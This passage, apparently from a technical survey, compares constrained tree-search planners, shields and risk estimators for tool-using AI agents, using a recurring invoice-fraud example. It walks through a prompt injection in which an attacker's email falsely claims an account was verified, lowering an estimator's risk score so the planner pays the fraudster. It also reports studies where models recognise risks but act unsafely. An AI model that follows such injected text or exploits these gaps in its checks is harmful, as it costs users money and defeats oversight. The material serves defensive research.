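Step 2 removes the unfamiliar actions from the check but leaves them in the tree. The planner therefore can't mark them unsafe in step 3, and in step 4 each gets a child, as safe actions do. In security terms, the method fails open, meaning it allows any action it can't check.

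In the invoice example, suppose the estimated risks are the critic's mean predictions: 0.02 for looking up the payee (A), 0.40 for paying the account in the email (B) and 0.10 for forwarding the invoice (C). With a budget of 0.10, the planner removes B if the networks' predictions for it agree. If they disagree, perhaps because the training data contained few payments to new accounts, B enters the tree. It then carries no penalty, because C-MCTS selects by plain UCT, which picked B in this example. Even a crude fixed penalty would have lowered B's score for its estimated risk of 0.40.

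The threshold mattered in Parthasarathy and colleagues' experiments on Rocksample, the rover task from the previous section, again with a budget of 1. With $\sigma_{\max} = 0.1$, the planner ignored most of the critic's predictions and its cost went over the budget. With $\sigma_{\max} = 0.5$, it stayed within the budget and had far fewer violations. A developer who lowered the threshold as a precaution, so that the planner acted only on reliable predictions, would get a less safe agent.

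The agent could instead prune actions on which the networks disagree, but the paper doesn't test this. Pruning would also remove safe but unfamiliar actions, and if no actions remained, the agent would need a fallback, such as asking the user. These drawbacks are acceptable for a bank transfer but not for a web search.

Compared with CC-POMCP, the planner that adjusts $\lambda$ as it searches, C-MCTS reached higher rewards with about a thousandth of the search:

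| Rocksample map | C-MCTS, 1,024 iterations | CC-POMCP, about 1 million iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.93 | 13.72 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 11.0 | 9.83 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 7.14 | 5.26 |

C-MCTS had fewer violations than CC-POMCP, although it operated closer to the budget. Parthasarathy and colleagues explain that CC-POMCP estimates cost from individual simulations, which vary widely, and so acts too cautiously in some runs. The iteration counts leave out the work of training C-MCTS's critic, which is worthwhile only if the agent meets the same kind of task many times.

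The critic also learns the errors in its training simulator. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained it with a simulated rover sensor that was more accurate than the real one. When the sensor model was wrong by up to 32.5%, the planner violated the budget because the critic relied too heavily on the sensor. With an error of up to 11.7%, the planner was safer. In a separate grid task, wind pushed the agent off course with probability 0.3. The training simulator used a probability of 0.25, and the fast simulator had no wind. C-MCTS still had no violations, while CC-POMCP, which had only the windless model, took a path that led to some violations. A moderately wrong training simulator can therefore be good enough. For the invoice agent, the training simulator would have to be a mock mailbox and bank, where thousands of payments could go to fraudsters without anyone losing money.

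### A curve of cost against reward

A single $\lambda$ sets one exchange rate between cost and reward, and until it settles, the planner gathers data on plans that are too risky or too cautious. T-UCT, the planner in *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024), instead stores the whole trade-off at each node as a Pareto curve, which lists the cost and reward of the best plans from that node. A plan stays on the list only if no other plan, and no random mixture of plans, does at least as well on both.

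With the averages used before, the invoice agent has three points: A (risk 0.02, reward 0.50), B (risk 0.40, reward 0.70), and C (risk 0.10, reward 0.30). C drops out because A has a lower risk and a higher reward. The curve is the straight line from A to B, and each point on it represents choosing B with a certain probability and A otherwise.

The planner builds an action's curve by averaging the curves of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and adding the step's cost and reward. It then merges the curves of all actions at the node and deletes the points that others beat.

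How the planner picks an action depends on where the budget falls on the curve. If every point is within budget, it takes the action with the highest reward. If every point is over budget, it takes the cheapest. Otherwise it finds the nearest cost below the budget, $c_{\text{low}}$, and the nearest above, $c_{\text{high}}$, and takes the costlier action with probability

$$p = \frac{d - c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}$$

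For the invoice with a budget of 0.10, the probability of paying the attacker's account is $(0.10 - 0.02)/(0.40 - 0.02) = 0.08/0.38$, or about 21%, the mixture that CC-POMCP approached by adjusting $\lambda$. This mixture is optimal for that budget, so a better algorithm won't remove it; the problem itself has to change. A budget of 0.21 would raise the probability to one half, and a budget of 0.02 would lower it to zero. With a budget of zero, both points are over budget and T-UCT picks A because it has the lower risk. T-UCT always selects an action, so a developer who wants refusal has to add "stop and ask the user" to the tree as an action.

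After each step, the planner has to update its risk budget. The budget for the rest of the plan is 0.02 if the draw picks A and 0.40 if it picks B, the dangerous payment. These average 0.10 over the draw. So if the draw picks B, the planner raises the budget to cover that payment.

The budget must also account for outcomes that didn't happen, and Kurečka and colleagues found an error in how CC-POMCP does this. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first, a cost of 1 is unavoidable. In the second, the planner can choose how much to risk. The unavoidable cost adds 0.5 to the expected cost, which uses the whole budget, so the planner must take no risk in the second state. CC-POMCP keeps a budget of 0.5 in both states and uses it in the second, for an expected cost of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. T-UCT uses the curves to divide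 the budget correctly, assigning 1 to the first state and 0 to the second.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that, if some plan can meet the budget, enough simulations per decision will keep T-UCT's expected cost from exceeding the budget by more than a chosen margin, however small. As with CC-POMCP, the theorem doesn't give the number of simulations needed. T-UCT's exploration bonus also raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimate of a branch that hasn't been simulated, whereas CVaR-MCTS raised the cost estimate of rarely tried actions. T-UCT turns the bonus off when it chooses the action to execute.

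The tests covered 1,144 configurations on small grids, 2,304 on large grids and 600 in a model of midtown Manhattan, with 300 runs of each. On the grids, a robot collected gold among traps. In Manhattan, a vehicle could accept or refuse maintenance requests, earning a reward of 1 for each one it reached and incurring a cost of 0.1 if it arrived late. A configuration counted as satisfied if its average cost per run was within the budget.

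In Manhattan, T-UCT stayed within the cost budget in about 74% of configurations and CC-POMCP in about 94%, but CC-POMCP did so by refusing almost every request, and T-UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. A third planner, RAMCP, which ignores cost while building the tree and considers it only when choosing the action, stayed within budget in about 25%. On small grid maps where a trap could destroy the robot, T-UCT stayed within budget in 78% of configurations and CC-POMCP in 59%. On large grid maps where traps added a fixed cost, T-UCT did so in 81% and CC-POMCP in 91%. T-UCT's main advantage is that it gets work done within a budget, so someone who cares only about staying within the budget has less reason to switch to it.

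Kurečka and colleagues also report a looser measure, which is met when a statistical test can rule out an expected cost more than 0.05 above the budget. T-UCT met it in every Manhattan configuration. In Manhattan, the 0.05 margin equals half a late arrival. On the maps where a trap destroys the robot, the same margin allows a chance of destruction five percentage points above the budget.

T-UCT averaged about 390 simulations per decision in Manhattan, far fewer than the tail-risk planners in the previous section. At one second per simulation, a language-model agent would still take more than six minutes to choose one tool call. Neither C-MCTS nor T-UCT has been tested with a language model proposing the actions.

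### Small repeated losses and one irreversible loss

An expected-cost budget limits the average loss, which is useful when the user's actual loss is likely to be close to the average. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases of €1 each, and each has an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the expected loss is €100 and the actual loss will almost always be between €80 and €120. A single payment of €4,000 with a 2.5% chance of fraud has the same expected loss, but the user will lose either nothing or €4,000. CVaR distinguishes these two cases, but a CVaR budget still permits the €4,000 payment if the budget is large enough.

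Averaging risk over many tasks doesn't help when the harm is irreversible. In the invoice example, each task carries the budgeted 10% chance of harm, so the chance of at least one harm in ten independent tasks is about 65%. The user can treat a late fee as a running cost, but if the agent deletes a company's only backup, there may be no later tasks over which to average the loss.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, replace a limit on average damage with one that must hold with probability one. Their example has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward, does one unit of damage and returns to the same state. Going right ends the run. If every run is limited to one unit, the best plan goes left once and then right. If only average damage is limited to one unit, a planner that keeps no record of past damage would go left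 with probability one half each time. Its average damage is then one unit, but a quarter of its runs do two units or more and about 3% do five or more.

To enforce the absolute limit, the planner keeps track of how much damage it may still do. For each action it also computes $k_*(s,a)$, the smallest remaining allowance that is certain to be enough:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\left[\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\right]$$

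The maximum is over every possible next state $s'$, and $\mathbf 1_d$ is 1 if the step could do damage and 0 otherwise. The planner removes any action whose $k_*$ exceeds the remaining allowance. The formula ignores how likely each possible outcome is, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a certain one.

With an allowance of zero, this rule removes B from the invoice example, but it also removes A (2% risk) and C (10% risk), so the agent can do nothing. Almost every useful action could conceivably end badly, so a ban on any risk of harm usually leaves no plan. A workable rule bans something a program can recognise, such as a payment to an account that isn't in the address book. This removes B and keeps A. Permission rules for tool calls take this form. The developer still bears the risk of whatever the condition misses, such as a payment to a fraudster who has already got a false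 entry into the address book.

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run ends in failure, which places it between a limit on the average and an absolute ban. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) estimates that probability with a neural network, and describes an earlier planner by Ayton and Williams that prunes branches violating such a limit. If harm either happens or doesn't and is assigned a cost of 1, its expected cost equals its probability, so for the invoice a chance limit of 10% is the same as the budget of 0.10. The difference comes from randomising between actions, which ConstrainedZero doesn't do, according to Kurečka and colleagues. A planner that must commit to one action under a 10% limit picks A every time and gives up only 0.04 in expected reward. For most users that is a good trade, and a developer can get it just by forbidding random mixtures.

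A penalty or an expected budget suits losses that are small, frequent and recoverable, but a branch should be removed when it could cause harm that must not happen even once and a check can recognise that harm in advance. When harm is irreversible and no check can recognise it, theory offers little help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that few theoretical results deal with irreversible costs. It also notes that two existing guarantees for initially unknown safety constraints assume that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe with room to spare, that someone periodically resets it, and that it observes the safety costs. A reset can't reverse a completed transfer, and the invoice agent may not observe the cost until the real supplier asks about the missing payment weeks later.

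### Shields and winning regions

The most demanding test keeps a branch only if the agent can provably still avoid disaster after taking it. A component that enforces such a test is called a shield. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, build one for planners that can't see the true state. They require the agent to reach a goal with probability one and an unsafe state with probability zero.

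The shield uses the set of states that are still possible given what the agent has done and observed, regardless of how likely each state is. Such a set is winning if some policy meets both requirements whichever state in the set is the true one. Before the agent starts, Sheng and colleagues compute a collection of winning sets, called the winning region. During planning, the shield allows an action only if every set it could lead to is in this region.

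After the invoice agent reads the email, two states are possible: the account number is the supplier's, or it is not. Paying that account immediately (B) could lose the money in the second state, so the shield removes B even if fraud is very unlikely. Looking up the payee (A) shows which state the agent is in. If the numbers match, the agent pays, and if they don't, it pays the account in the address book. Both results are winning, so the shield keeps A. Unlike the rule of Castellano and colleagues applied to the estimated risks, the shield leaves the agent an action to take, but only because the model assumes that the address book is correct and leaves out the 2% risk of A.

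Sheng and colleagues apply the shield in two ways. Prior pruning removes unsafe actions at the root before the search begins. On-the-fly backtracking also checks every action inside the simulations and prunes wherever a set falls outside the region. On-the-fly backtracking is better because, with prior pruning, the planner still estimates the value of a safe first move from simulations that later take unsafe actions. In a 9 × 9 grid where a robot had to refuel, the unshielded planner entered unsafe states an average of 40 times per run and scored 742. Both shields reduced the count to zero, but prior pruning scored −262 and on-the-fly backtracking scored 905.

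These results require a model that contains every possible state and transition and specifies which states are unsafe. The agent must also start inside the winning region. The planner must keep track of all possible states, but it only approximates them with a sample of up to thousands. If the sample misses the one state in which the account is false, the shield will let the payment through. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on the sample being large enough.

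The region also takes a lot of computation to find, because it consists of sets of states, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. For a refuelling model with only 1,081 states, the computation didn't finish within an hour. Splitting the grid into rooms and solving each one separately made it possible to handle models with more than a million states, but the result can leave out some safe sets.

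*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to changing surroundings, where a robot moves among pedestrians whose paths it doesn't know. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps, and the method draws a margin around each prediction based on how wrong recent predictions were. It then computes the winning regions backwards from the third step, and there is no shield beyond that step. With 45 pedestrians from one set of real recordings, the robot kept its distance 97.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% without a shield. The guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because it covers only an average of at least 95% of the time, again assuming a large enough sample. That is tolerable for a robot that sometimes comes too close to someone, but a bank transfer needs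 a limit on the chance that the harm ever happens.

A shield can also work without a proof. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), an expert writes a rule but leaves one value unset, such as $x$ in "move fast if the path is clear with probability at least $x$". A solver finds the value of $x$ that matches as many of the planner's past decisions as possible, and the shield then blocks actions that break the rule. The expert can also set a minimum for $x$. This is much easier than modelling every state, and it caught errors that Mazzi and colleagues had deliberately introduced into the planner's settings. But the rule is fitted to the planner's usual behaviour, so it may allow payments to unverified accounts if the planner has regularly made them.

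### What a tool environment doesn't supply

Computing a winning region requires a list of every state the agent might reach. A grid's squares can all be listed, but nobody can list every state for an agent that uses email and payment tools. An email can contain any text, a payment tool may change its behaviour after an update, and a colleague who receives a forwarded invoice may do anything with it. If the developer lists only the foreseeable states, the proof covers only those, and an attacker can look for others.

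A more realistic option is to model the procedure the agent must follow. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents in jobs such as booking business travel. Language models translate a written manual into rules about the order of tool calls, for example that the agent must check the distance for a route before booking a trip on it. A program turns the rules into a finite game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. A call is safe if the run can still comply with the manual after it. The shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests what to do first, because an agent that is only refused may keep repeating the blocked call.

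For the invoice, the manual could require a successful address-book lookup before any payment to that payee. The shield would then block B and advise A. Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR in eight domains and found that small open models with the shield complied more often than unshielded commercial models. This is direct evidence that shielding can work with language models. However, the translation of the manual passes a series of test cases, which, as Anand and colleagues say, doesn't prove that it captures every requirement. A language model also interprets the task and some tool results while the agent runs, so the formal check may rely on a wrong interpretation. Even an agent that complies with the manual can cause harm if the manual allows harmful actions.

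MENTOR checks the calls an agent proposes one at a time. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) applies a similar idea inside a tree search guided by a language model. The method extracts symbolic constraints from instructions in ordinary language and uses them to determine which actions may enter the tree. The model scores only those actions, so a high score can't bring back an excluded one. The paper reports that performance stays stable when some of the constraints are moderately wrong, but this doesn't show that the search stays safe, because a search that has lost the constraint against unverified accounts may still complete the payment task very well.

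## Where does the risk estimate come from?

The examples so far used invented risk figures for the invoice agent, such as 0.02 for looking up the payee (A) and 0.40 for paying the account in the email (B). A working agent needs a figure for every call it considers, and even a good selection rule will select bad calls if the figures are wrong. The figures can come from fixed labels on the tools, the agent's own model, a separate verifier, or a simulator that predicts what each call would do.

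### Fixed labels

With fixed labels, the developer gives each tool a risk value or tier in advance and the planner looks it up. The lookup takes almost no computation per node, and an email can't change the label because the label doesn't depend on anything the agent reads. Labels of 0.02 for the address book and 0.40 for the payment function would reproduce the figures for A and B. But once the agent has found the supplier's real account, paying it calls the same function, so the correct payment also gets 0.40 and is penalised as much as the fraudulent one.

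*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) identifies six ways the risk of an action can change while the tool stays the same. The action may do more harm in itself, affect more people, hit a more vulnerable target or disable something that other systems rely on. It may also be harder to intercept beforehand or to undo afterwards. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one, but the shutdown tool would have the same label in both.

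A developer can make the label depend on the action's arguments, for example by giving a low risk value to payments into accounts in the address book. A label like this is close to a permission rule.

### Asking the agent's own model

The model that proposes a tool call can also estimate its risk. Its context includes the user's request and every earlier tool result, so it can distinguish a payment to a known account from a payment to a new one. This takes an extra model call per node, and these model calls become slower and more expensive as the history grows.

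Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested how well models recognise danger. They ran agents in ToolEmu, a sandbox in which a language model plays the part of the tools, and kept 328 runs in which an agent had taken a risky action. They turned each run into three tests:

1. In the knowledge test, the model reads an abstract description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky. For example, a user with a full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
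2. In the identification test, the model answers the same question about the actual record of the run, with its instructions, tool calls and results.
3. In the execution test, the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action and chooses what to do next. Another language model scores the safety of its choice from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

Across nine models, the average pass rates were 99.3%, 78.2% and 13.3%. The rate fell 21 points when the models had to recognise the danger in a real record, and another 65 when they had to avoid it themselves. Extra reasoning didn't close the gap. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 99.4%, 88.4% and 15.6%. The gap between judging and acting also wasn't noticeably smaller in models that ranked higher for general ability.

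This is partly encouraging, because judging is the better of the two skills and a planner can ask for a judgement before it acts. But all 328 runs were risky, so the knowledge and identification tests measure only missed dangers, not false alarms, and a model that answered "yes" every time would score 100% on them. The 13.3% also isn't a rate for ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong.

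Newer models still have the problem. Shang and colleagues tested 20 of them on 1,249 items, scoring whether the model's reasoning recognised the risk separately from whether its action was safe. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27–40% when there wasn't. Models that recognised the risk tended to act more safely, but recognising it didn't guarantee a safe action. The original scenarios involve no attackers, so the unsafe actions are the agents' own mistakes.

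Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested how well language models judge the safety of actions in a simple driving simulation, counting both false alarms and missed dangers. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, recognised 92% of the unsafe actions but accepted only 2% of the safe ones. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 95% of the safe actions but recognised only 5% of the unsafe ones. If used as a risk term, GPT-5's answers would penalise nearly every branch and Llama's hardly any, so neither would help a planner rank its options.

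### A separate verifier

Tang and colleagues used the gap they had found to build a verifier, which is the same model as the agent with a different prompt. It reads the run and the proposed action before the action executes. If it finds a risk, it returns a critique and the agent proposes something else. Because the models had done best on abstract descriptions, another prompt first rewrites the run in general terms. In one case about sharing financial data, the verifier objected to details such as the date range when it worked without the abstract description, but with it, the verifier flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

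On the execution test, the average pass rate of eight models rose by 55.3 percentage points, from 14.0% to 69.3%. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, which is a different measure. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt produced 31 points of the rise without a verifier. Agents with the verifier were about as helpful as agents with the safety instructions, and in a test with GPT-4o-mini, one round of critique produced most of the gain. However, each node needs two more model calls, one to summarise and one to judge, and the agents still failed almost a third of the tests. The grader was also a language model, so it may miss some of the same risks as the verifier.

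A trained verifier can be much faster. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, so the computation per check doesn't grow with the history. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and computes one score for immediate harm and another for drift towards harm. The drift score is for cases where every step looks routine, such as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. To train this score, Lin and colleagues also label the steps before a harmful one, giving earlier steps smaller values.

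DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds per call, while Lin and colleagues say that guards built on language models often take several seconds. If T-UCT called a guard once in each of its roughly 390 simulations per decision, DreamGuard would add about 10 seconds, and a guard that took two seconds would add 13 minutes. In a test with running agents, DreamGuard preserved about 90% of the agents' usefulness, but its safety rate was about 73%, which is too low for it to be the only protection for a bank account.

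### Training on consequences

A verifier that learns from labels on single actions can miss the point at which disaster becomes unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues therefore train their guardrail, ReGuard, on what happens later in the run. They define a margin $\ell(s)$ that measures how far state $s$ is from failure and is negative once the agent has failed. The guardrail learns the value

$$V(z) = \max_\pi\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

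where $z$ is its internal representation of the text so far and $\pi$ is a policy. $V(z)$ is the smallest margin the agent will reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on. A negative value means that no policy can avoid failure. The guardrail calculates the same quantity for each proposed action and replaces the action if the result is not positive.

In a shopping test of ReGuard, the user's budget is $50, the cart holds seven items worth $469.89, and the agent can remove five before checkout. An unguarded Llama model began by removing items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. With two removals left, the two cheapest items still in the cart cost $50.99 together ($16.99 and $34.00), so the agent could no longer meet the budget, even though each removal had lowered the total. ReGuard finished with a cart worth $40.94.

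Across eight such carts, ReGuard succeeded in seven and the small Llama models in four or five. GPT-4o also succeeded in seven, without special training. In the driving task, ReGuard accepted 99% of the safe actions but recognised only 56% of the unsafe ones, because it overestimated its ability to recover. Pandya and colleagues also trained a guard to predict only whether the next step would fail, but its warnings came too late for even a good recovery policy to help.

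ReGuard has one billion parameters, so running it at each node takes little compute. Training it is harder because, like C-MCTS's critic, it must learn from a simulator that reliably indicates whether a run ended in harm.

### Simulating the call

A simulator predicts what a tool would return, so the planner can look several steps ahead without calling the real tool. The simulator needs the proposed call, the current state and usually the history. Predicting one result takes a model call and judging it takes another, so a simulation several steps deep takes several times as many model calls as a single judgement.

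*ARTIS* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rehearse a task before doing it. The agent makes up to five attempts with a language model simulating the tools, and evaluates what went wrong after each one. It then condenses the attempts into advice and carries out the task once for real. A tree-search planner could use the same simulator to predict the results of its branches, although *ARTIS* itself doesn't use tree search.

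In a first trial, the agent rehearsed with its own model, Qwen3-8B, as the simulator, without training it for that role. The agent did worse than with no rehearsal, and more attempts didn't help. Rehearsing in a copy of the real environment did help, so the problem was the simulator. Zeng and colleagues explain that because most tool calls succeed, a simulator can be accurate on average and still miss the rare failures that do the most damage.

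A better simulator was trained on about 50,000 real tool calls, deliberately including many failures. Some of the failures came from weak agents that often made mistakes. For rarer errors, a language model read the tool's source code and wrote calls that would trigger them. The training weights each example by the inverse of how often its outcome occurs. If a transfer tool succeeded 950 times and failed for lack of funds 50 times, each failure counts 19 times as much as a success.

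| Simulator | Tasks completed | Outputs over 95% similar to the real tool's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 27.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, failure-driven training | 29.5% | 95.4% |
| Real environment | 30.5% | – |

The agent completed 21.0% of the tasks without rehearsal. It completed 25.5% when it revised each step without a simulator, and the same share with the untrained simulator, so simulation was worthwhile only after the simulator was trained.

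For Zeng and colleagues, however, a failure is an error in using a tool or completing a task. A transfer to the attacker causes no such error, and even a perfect simulator of the bank would return an ordinary confirmation. The risk score and cost term in *Lookahead-R* have the same limitation. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B predicts each tool's response and the probability that the call will fail, and the model is instructed to raise that probability when arguments are missing.

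*SafeAgent* (2025) comes closer to simulating harm. One of its two simulators is told to return dangerous results, such as an email with a phishing link. This can show what might go wrong with a plan, but not how likely that is, because the simulator produces threats on purpose.

Agents also have trouble using simulations. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, reports that agents rarely call a simulator when they have the choice and often misuse its predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that forcing agents to simulate could make them perform worse. In tree search, the program can run the simulator at every node, so the agent doesn't have to decide to call it, but the predictions can still be wrong or misunderstood. Giving the simulator read-only access to the real environment, as *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling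 without Environment Replica* (2026) does, can make its predictions more accurate. In the invoice example, the simulator could read the real address book and simulate only the payment.

### Calibration

If a planner compares risk with a budget, the estimates have to match how often harm occurs. An estimator is calibrated if about 10% of the actions it scores at 0.10 turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other score. If the true rate is 25%, a €4,000 payment scored at 0.10 has an expected loss of €1,000, but the planner calculates €400 and would wrongly allow the payment under a €500 budget.

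Calibration on average isn't enough. Suppose an estimator gives 800 past payments a score of 0.10 each:

| Recipient | Payments | Fraudulent | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known account | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| New account | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| All | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The estimator is perfectly calibrated on these payments, but it scores payments to known and new accounts the same, even though paying a known account is far safer. Rescaling the scores can't separate the two groups, so the developer has to give the estimator more information or calibrate it separately for new accounts. The estimator also remains calibrated only while the mix of payments stays the same, and an attacker can change the mix by sending more invoices with new accounts.

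Search makes estimation errors worse. If ten payments are equally dangerous but their risk estimates range from 0.10 to 0.70, the planner will prefer the one at 0.10, whose error makes it look safest. Estimates for rare harms are also hard to calibrate, for the same reason that tail costs are hard to estimate. After 300 payments without fraud, the true fraud rate could still be almost 1%.

Lin and colleagues calibrated DreamGuard's thresholds using only safe runs. This lets them limit how often the guard interrupts a safe agent, but they can't use this calibration to estimate how many dangerous actions score below the threshold.

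### Pruning on biased scores

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why averaging a noisy judge's repeated answers can fail to correct its errors when the planner removes low-scoring branches. The paper's scores measure how useful a candidate action is, not how harmful, but the argument about errors applies to both.

They split the error of a score into random noise, which averages out, and a bias of at most $L$, which doesn't. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and $L$ is 5. Two equally good candidates could then differ by 10 points through bias alone, so the planner should delete the lower one only if the observed gap is above 10. Bias could also shrink a real gap by 10 points. A candidate therefore has to be more than 20 points worse than the best, or $4L$, before this rule is sure to remove it. Including noise, Qian and colleagues prove that the rule safely removes candidate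 $m$ if

$$2u(n_m) + 2u(n_{m^*}) < \Delta_m - 4L - \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the true gap between $m$ and the best candidate $m^*$, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerated loss, and $u(n)$ is the allowance for noise after $n$ scores. Repeated scoring reduces $u$ towards zero but leaves $4L$ unchanged.

One test used 24 route-planning problems with 50 cities. A language model scored candidates for the next city, and an exact solver supplied the right answer. At steps where the right city wasn't the nearest one, the right city's average rank was 5.11, whether the model scored each candidate once or 16 times. Even with 16 scores, keeping only the top four candidates removed the right city at 64.4% of these steps. This cutoff eliminated the best route at one or more of these steps in all 24 problems.

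PAC-CF (the second part is short for "conformal filtering") doesn't try to correct the scores. It measures how far below the leader a good candidate may score, and keeps everything within that distance:

1. Run the search without PAC-CF on a set of calibration tasks, and record the scores at every step.
2. Use a checker to find which candidates led to a valid solution.
3. At each step that had a valid candidate, subtract the best valid candidate's score from the highest score. Keep the largest such gap for each task.
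4. Sort the gaps of the $n$ tasks. For 95% coverage, take the gap at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
5. In use, remove only candidates whose score is further below the leader than the threshold.

In Qian and colleagues' example, the agent has to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Three first moves score 82, 80 and 76, and only the one scoring 76 can lead to a solution. Keeping only the top two would discard that move, while PAC-CF keeps it if the threshold is at least 6.

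Calibration guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a valid candidate survives pruning at every step that had one. The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, and it covers only the path that the original search would have taken. Once pruning changes the search, the agent may reach steps that the guarantee doesn't cover. A developer who changes the scoring model, the search method or the type of task has to calibrate again.

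Qian and colleagues tested PAC-CF with five search methods on arithmetic, block-stacking and tool-use tasks. On average, it cut model requests by 6–9% and tokens by 7–10%. Task performance rose by about one point with a limit of 100 requests per task and by 0.8 points with a limit of 200, but there was no clear difference with 300 or 500. ToolTree gained the most, at 4.4 points. With a different scoring model, PAC-CF still reduced requests and tokens, but changes in performance ranged from −0.62 to +0.08 points.

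PAC-CF protects useful branches from removal. To build a safety gate, which has to remove dangerous branches, a developer could reverse the method by collecting harmful actions and choosing a risk threshold that catches 95% of them. Qian and colleagues don't test this. The guarantee would again require future harmful actions to resemble the collected ones, and an attacker has a strong incentive to use actions that don't.

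### When the estimator reads the attacker's text

Tang and colleagues' verifier, DreamGuard and Lookahead-R's world model all take the history of tool results as input, which for the invoice agent includes the email. Suppose the email falsely claims that the finance department has already checked the new account, and the estimator lowers B's risk from 0.40 to 0.05 as a result. With $\lambda = 1$, B's score in the earlier example rises from 0.45 to 0.80, above A's 0.65, and the planner picks the fraudulent payment. Running the estimator 16 times wouldn't help, because the input would contain the same false claim each time.

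The developer can withhold the email from the estimator. The estimator could instead receive the user's request, the tool's name, the amount and account number in fixed formats, the source of each value, and whether the account is in the address book. It would then be judging a €4,000 payment to an account that came from an email and isn't in the address book. The attacker could still choose the amount and account number, but couldn't add text to justify them.

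The developer should also withhold from the estimator free-text arguments, such as a payment reference, and the agent's own reasoning, which may repeat the attacker's claims. The developer should write the tool descriptions the estimator uses, because descriptions from outsiders are also a risk. A summary like the one in Tang and colleagues' method isn't a safe substitute for withholding the text, because the summarizing model has to read the email and may include the false assurance.

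Withholding text makes some judgements less accurate. The estimator can't detect that the email is worded like a scam, or that a supplier's notice of a new bank account is genuine. It would treat an honest change of account like a fraudulent one, and the user would have to confirm it. Withholding text makes a simulator even less accurate, because it can't predict how a colleague would respond to a forwarded invoice without knowing what the invoice says.

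## What may an agent do while it is still searching?

A chess program can try a losing move thousands of times during its search without moving a piece on the real board. LATS and ToolTree run their tools as they search, so the actions they try can have real effects.

How much the agent can safely try depends on where it tries its calls:

| Where the agent tries a call | What it can undo | What it can't undo |
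|---|---|---|
| The real environment | Changes on its own side, such as an open page or a half-filled form | Emails, payments, deletions and anything else that has reached a server or a person |
| A resettable copy | Everything inside the copy, by restoring a saved state | Anything that leaves the copy, such as a message sent through a real mail server |
| A predicted world | Nothing needs undoing, because no tool runs | The real call that follows, if the prediction was wrong |

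Even reading can have lasting effects in the real environment. Opening an email may send the sender a receipt, and requesting a web page can reveal the user's private data to whoever runs the site if the address contains that data.

### Trying calls in the real environment

ToolTree has a language model score each call twice, both times from 0 to 1. The score $r_{\text{pre}}$ is the usefulness forecast that decides which calls enter the tree. ToolTree runs a tool as soon as its search selects the call, and $r_{\text{post}}$ then rates the output. Yang and colleagues multiply UCT's bonus by the forecast:

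$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{n(s,a)}}\,\times\, r_{\text{pre}}(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average of the $r_{\text{post}}$ scores from that branch. The constant $c$ and the visit counts are the same as in UCT. The planner stops expanding a branch if its $r_{\text{post}}$ falls below a threshold.

Neither score measures harm. In the first invoice table, paying the account in the email (B) scored 0.07 higher than looking up the payee (A). Suppose the model predicts a usefulness of 0.9 for B and 0.5 for A. With the same visits and averages and a $c$ of $\sqrt 2$, B scores 1.60 and A scores 1.10, a lead of 0.50. ToolTree then pays the attacker, the bank returns a confirmation, and $r_{\text{post}}$ is probably high as well. Even if it were low, the money would already be gone, and the score would only keep the agent from building on the payment. ToolTree reuses the result of an identical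 call only within a single simulation, so the payment could be made twice if two branches contain it.

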